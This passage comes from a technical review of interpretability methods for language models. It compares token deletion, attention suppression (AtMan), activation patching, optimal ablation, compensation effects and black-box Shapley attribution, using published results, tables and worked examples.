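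An experimenter who runs the model can avoid some of the side effects of deletion listed in step 2, for example by keeping the original position numbers after deleting a token. Replacing a word with one that fits the sentence keeps the grammar intact, but the score then also depends on the new word. Pham and colleagues found with BERT that deleting one word does far less damage than LIME's random deletions.

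Step 5 is true only for some comparisons. For a prompt of 170 tokens, AtMan takes 171 runs, far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000 but as many as deleting each token in turn. ContextCite can score the same prompt's sentences with 32 masks. Causal tracing takes many more runs than AtMan or ContextCite. Restoring every state in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, takes 4,800 runs for a ten-token prompt and ten draws of noise.

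### Intact text, altered states

A model doesn't compute with the text itself after the embedding layer, so leaving the text intact protects only the first step of the computation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared deleting tokens with blocking attention to them in Gemma-2b. The table gives the percentage of perturbed reviews that were off-distribution for the instruction-following version of the model, averaged over removal rates from 10 to 50 percent of the tokens.

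| Method that chose the tokens | Deleted | Blocked from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 19.9 | 80.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 32.8 | 62.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 81.4 | 74.1 |

Blocking did worse than deletion for two of the three methods. Complete blocking affects the other positions in the same way as deletion that keeps the original position numbers, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. Part of the gap may come from the measure, if the model still has to predict the blocked words. AtMan suppresses one token at a time and only partly, so its perturbations are smaller than these and should be milder. Deleting a single word should be milder for the same reason.

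Changing hidden states carries a similar risk. Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has three hidden units, and it chooses class A if any of them is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network chooses A. But only the third unit is active, and that unit outputs zero for all four natural states. An experimenter who looked only at the network's choice would wrongly think they had found how it normally recognizes class A.

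An intervention can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the model's behavior on others. Grant and colleagues call these dormant changes, and note that ruling them out would require testing every possible context.

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Their method adds a penalty when a patched state is far from the average of natural states that should carry the same information. A small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less successful. They acknowledge that this lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Liu and Chen's planted pathways support that caution, since a patched state could activate them while staying close to natural states.

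### What counts as removal

Setting an internal value to zero sounds like removing it, but zero can be a strong signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express any replacement as a dose. They use pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value *v* is

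$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is 1 for the neuron's own value, 0 for the midpoint *m*, which favors neither statement, and −1 for the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, so the neuron now indicates "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. Replacing values with their average over a dataset is neutral on average, but it can give a large dose for a pair whose two values are close.

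In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a way to choose the replacement. They distinguish two reasons why output gets worse when a component's value changes. One is deletion, the loss of information that the component carried. The other is spoofing, in which the new value misleads later layers, either because it suggests a different input or because it conflicts with the rest of the computation. Their method replaces the component with the constant that does the least harm:

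$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart they are. Fixing the component at any constant removes all the information it carries about the input, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson found that this extra damage is large in GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward networks, which they tested on prompts where the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero, 33.0 percent as much as the component's average value, and 17.7 percent as much as its value from another random prompt. So when researchers zero a component, most of the damage they measure seems to be spoofing.

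Optimal ablation is a good way to measure a component's importance across a task, but not to explain a single prompt. If the expectation covers only that prompt, the best constant is the component's own value, so every component scores zero. The constant therefore has to be optimized over a varied dataset. If every prompt in the dataset had the same answer, the constant could supply that answer. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because any value may give the model some information. Finally, the constant is found by optimization, and in Liu and Chen's tests, optimized interventions relied most on abnormal pathways.

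### When other components compensate

Removing a component may change the output by less than the component contributed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

Some of the compensation comes from layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state according to its size. Suppose one component contributes (3, 0), the rest of the model contributes (0, 4), and the rescaling divides by the vector's length. Removing the component changes the result from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). If the output is the sum of the two numbers, it falls by 0.4, although the component was contributing 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this effect averages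 around 30 percent of an attention head's direct contribution. The estimate is rough because the ratio varied so erratically that the study had to cap it between 0 and 100 percent for each token.

Ahmad and colleagues think the word "repair" is misleading. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict, then changed the dose in those neurons and measured what later units contributed. For most of these units, the contribution followed a straight line:

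$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope $\gamma_r$ of −1.5 contributes −1 at the normal dose of 1, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal is removed (λ = 0), it contributes 0.5. The unit appears to compensate for the missing signal, but it responds to the signal in the same way before and after the removal.

Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. But Ahmad and colleagues selected units connected with words such as "true" and "false", and they studied a single task, so their results may not explain compensation in general. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, well below the 30 percent figure for attention heads.

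If compensation works like this, the measured fall is still accurate. When a component contributes 3 and a later one cancels 1 of that, removing the first lowers the output by 2. That figure correctly predicts the effect of removing the component, but it understates the component's contribution. Deleting a word from the text sets off the same compensation, so the problem is no greater for internal methods. It does, however, weaken the claim that their scores show how much each part of the mechanism contributes.

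### Duplicates inside attention

Perturbing attention scores one at a time can miss an important token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If we remove the first position's attention score, the softmax moves that weight to the second position and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

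The gradient misses the tokens too. Let $a_j$ be the attention score for position *j*, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the rate at which the output *z* changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When the positions that receive most of the attention carry the same information, the differences in the sum are close to zero, no matter how much the output depends on those positions together. Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential 1 percent of attention weights in several models. They found it in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times each, depending on the model and dataset.

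They compare the problem to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would be fatal, stopping one soldier makes no difference, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. The method therefore changes the softmax during the backward pass so that the gradient approximates the effect of removing several scores together. They add that this is the right quantity only if the change one has in mind would affect all the scores at once.

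Suppressing tokens one at a time therefore misses duplicated facts, just as deleting them one at a time does. Random masks do better because some of them remove both copies of a fact, so each copy gets some credit.

### Information from other tokens

Step 4 also treats a position as equivalent to its token. By the middle layers, a position holds information from several tokens, as the Space Needle example showed for causal tracing. Suppressing attention to the position in every layer suppresses all of that information. If a model stores a summary of each sentence at the full stop, AtMan may give the full stop a high score, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the punctuation itself mattered.

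Deleting the full stop doesn't solve this, because the model also loses the place where it stored the summary. Replacing the token with another keeps the position available and changes only what the token itself contributed. Changing the input may therefore be the more direct way to find out the effect of a particular word.

### AtMan against other methods

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared AtMan with three other white-box methods on 350 SQuAD questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own method, MACS, doesn't use perturbation. In each layer, it takes the largest attention weight that any head gives to a prompt token, then multiplies these weights across layers. It applies a minimum so that one layer with almost no attention to the token can't reduce the product to zero. AttnLRP passes relevance backward through the model from the output.

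The first column of numbers below measures how well each method ranks the marked answer above the rest of the passage. The second, from a deletion test, measures how much more of the original answer remains after deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first than after deleting the highest-ranked first. Higher is better in both.

| Method | Finding the marked answer | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
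| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

AtMan found the marked answer about twice as well as rollout but did no better on the deletion test. This is a poor result for a method that is supposed to measure influence directly. In AtMan's original SQuAD test, by contrast, it had the highest precision of the methods compared. Lan and colleagues had to adapt AtMan's code to a different model, and the suppression strength that worked for one model may not suit another. The first column has a further weakness because it uses each method's score from its best step while the model writes the answer, and picking that step requires knowing the answer.

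AtMan was also slow. On 70 news articles of up to 3,936 tokens, it slowed generation from 7.46 to 1.66 tokens per second, while MACS slowed it to 5.69. AtMan's figure leaves out articles that took too long to finish, so it understates the difference. But AtMan needed only 1 percent more memory than the model alone, compared with 33 percent more for AttnLRP.

In this comparison, AtMan did worse than two other white-box methods. The comparison did not include LIME or simple deletion, so it does not show whether suppressing a token is better than deleting it.

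### Tests that repeat the method

Adding simple deletion would have raised a different problem. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. If the test removes only one token, its result is that token's leave-one-out effect, so no method can beat leave-one-out on it. Similarly, no method could beat AtMan on a test that suppressed one token's attention by the same amount as AtMan does.

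Leave-one-out's advantage is no longer guaranteed when the test removes more than one token. Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact and sentence C sets the tone. Deleting A or B alone lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.1, deleting C lowers it by 0.2, and deleting A and B together lowers it by 3. Leave-one-out ranks C first, which gives the best possible result if the test removes one sentence. If the test removes two, leave-one-out deletes C and only one of A and B, so a method that ranks A and B first does far better.

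Moving the test inside the model doesn't help, because the result still depends on the removal method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for the same circuit vary greatly with this method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods for the instruction-following version of Gemma and got inconsistent rankings from deletion, mask tokens and blocked attention. The rankings were consistent only when different language models filled the gaps with fluent text.

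Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are accurate either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored learned features inside a language model with several methods, then changed the features to measure their real effects. The methods' agreement with one another did not predict their agreement with those effects. A fairer comparison of suppression and deletion would judge both by a third operation, such as fluent replacement, on the same prompts.

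### Influence and evidence

Even a perfect measure of influence may not be what a user wants. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on language models that pick from a list of answers without writing any text. It used 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The input-side methods were leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite. The internal methods included AT2 and Jevidence. Jevidence uses the attention from the end of the prompt to each sentence or table row, and weights the attention heads to predict leave-one-out effects.

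On models built from Google's Gemma, Jevidence found the marked evidence more often than any of the other methods. ContextCite with 128 masks was among the strongest alternatives but took 68 to 88 times as long. Jevidence also beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models, although it was trained only on leave-one-out effects.

The two methods were good at different things, so this result isn't a clear win for the internal method. They did about equally well when removing one passage changed the prediction substantially. Jevidence, the internal method, did better when the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without it. In those cases the leave-one-out effect is small because the model didn't need that passage, so it correctly measures the passage's influence.

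The same applies to a test on 550 questions about financial reports, where the model had to judge a proposed answer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the letter "x", leave-one-out became much worse at finding the marked evidence, while Jevidence barely changed. But a model can reject "x" without using the report. Jevidence also found evidence for the right answer when the model had chosen a wrong one. This helps a user who wants to check an answer, but could mislead someone investigating why the model made the mistake.

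Cheng and colleagues distinguish influence from evidence and say they are looking for evidence. Their results therefore show that internal signals can be fast and useful, but do not test faithfulness.

### The case for black-box attribution

Most people who use language models can't access the models' internals. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post in favor of methods such as Shapley values, argues that work on internal mechanisms has so far delivered little to users. It treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so methods developed for classifiers apply to each prediction.

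Black-box methods also let users choose what to measure. Users can treat a place name of several tokens as one unit, score whole paragraphs, or replace a city with other cities to see how much that particular city mattered. The results also describe edits that users can make themselves. Someone who learns that deleting a sentence would change the answer can delete it, but they can't suppress attention through a chat window. For that person, the measurement should include the effect of broken grammar, because the edited prompt will have the same broken grammar.

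By the post's estimate, computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and explaining every token of an answer multiplies the number of scores to compute. Some commercial services return no log-probabilities, so small changes in the model's confidence go unnoticed. These limits seriously reduce precision, but a white-box method can't be used on such a service at all.

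Black-box methods also carry over more easily to new model architectures. In many of their layers, some recent models use linear attention, which combines earlier tokens into a running summary. Suppressing attention to a token in the ordinary attention layers doesn't remove its contribution to that summary, but deleting the token from the text does.

Deleting words from the prompt can't answer some of the questions developers have. If a model gives the wrong city for the Space Needle, it may have failed to retrieve the correct city, or a later layer may have overridden it. Both failures can produce the same outputs for every shortened prompt, so telling them apart requires inspecting or changing the hidden states.
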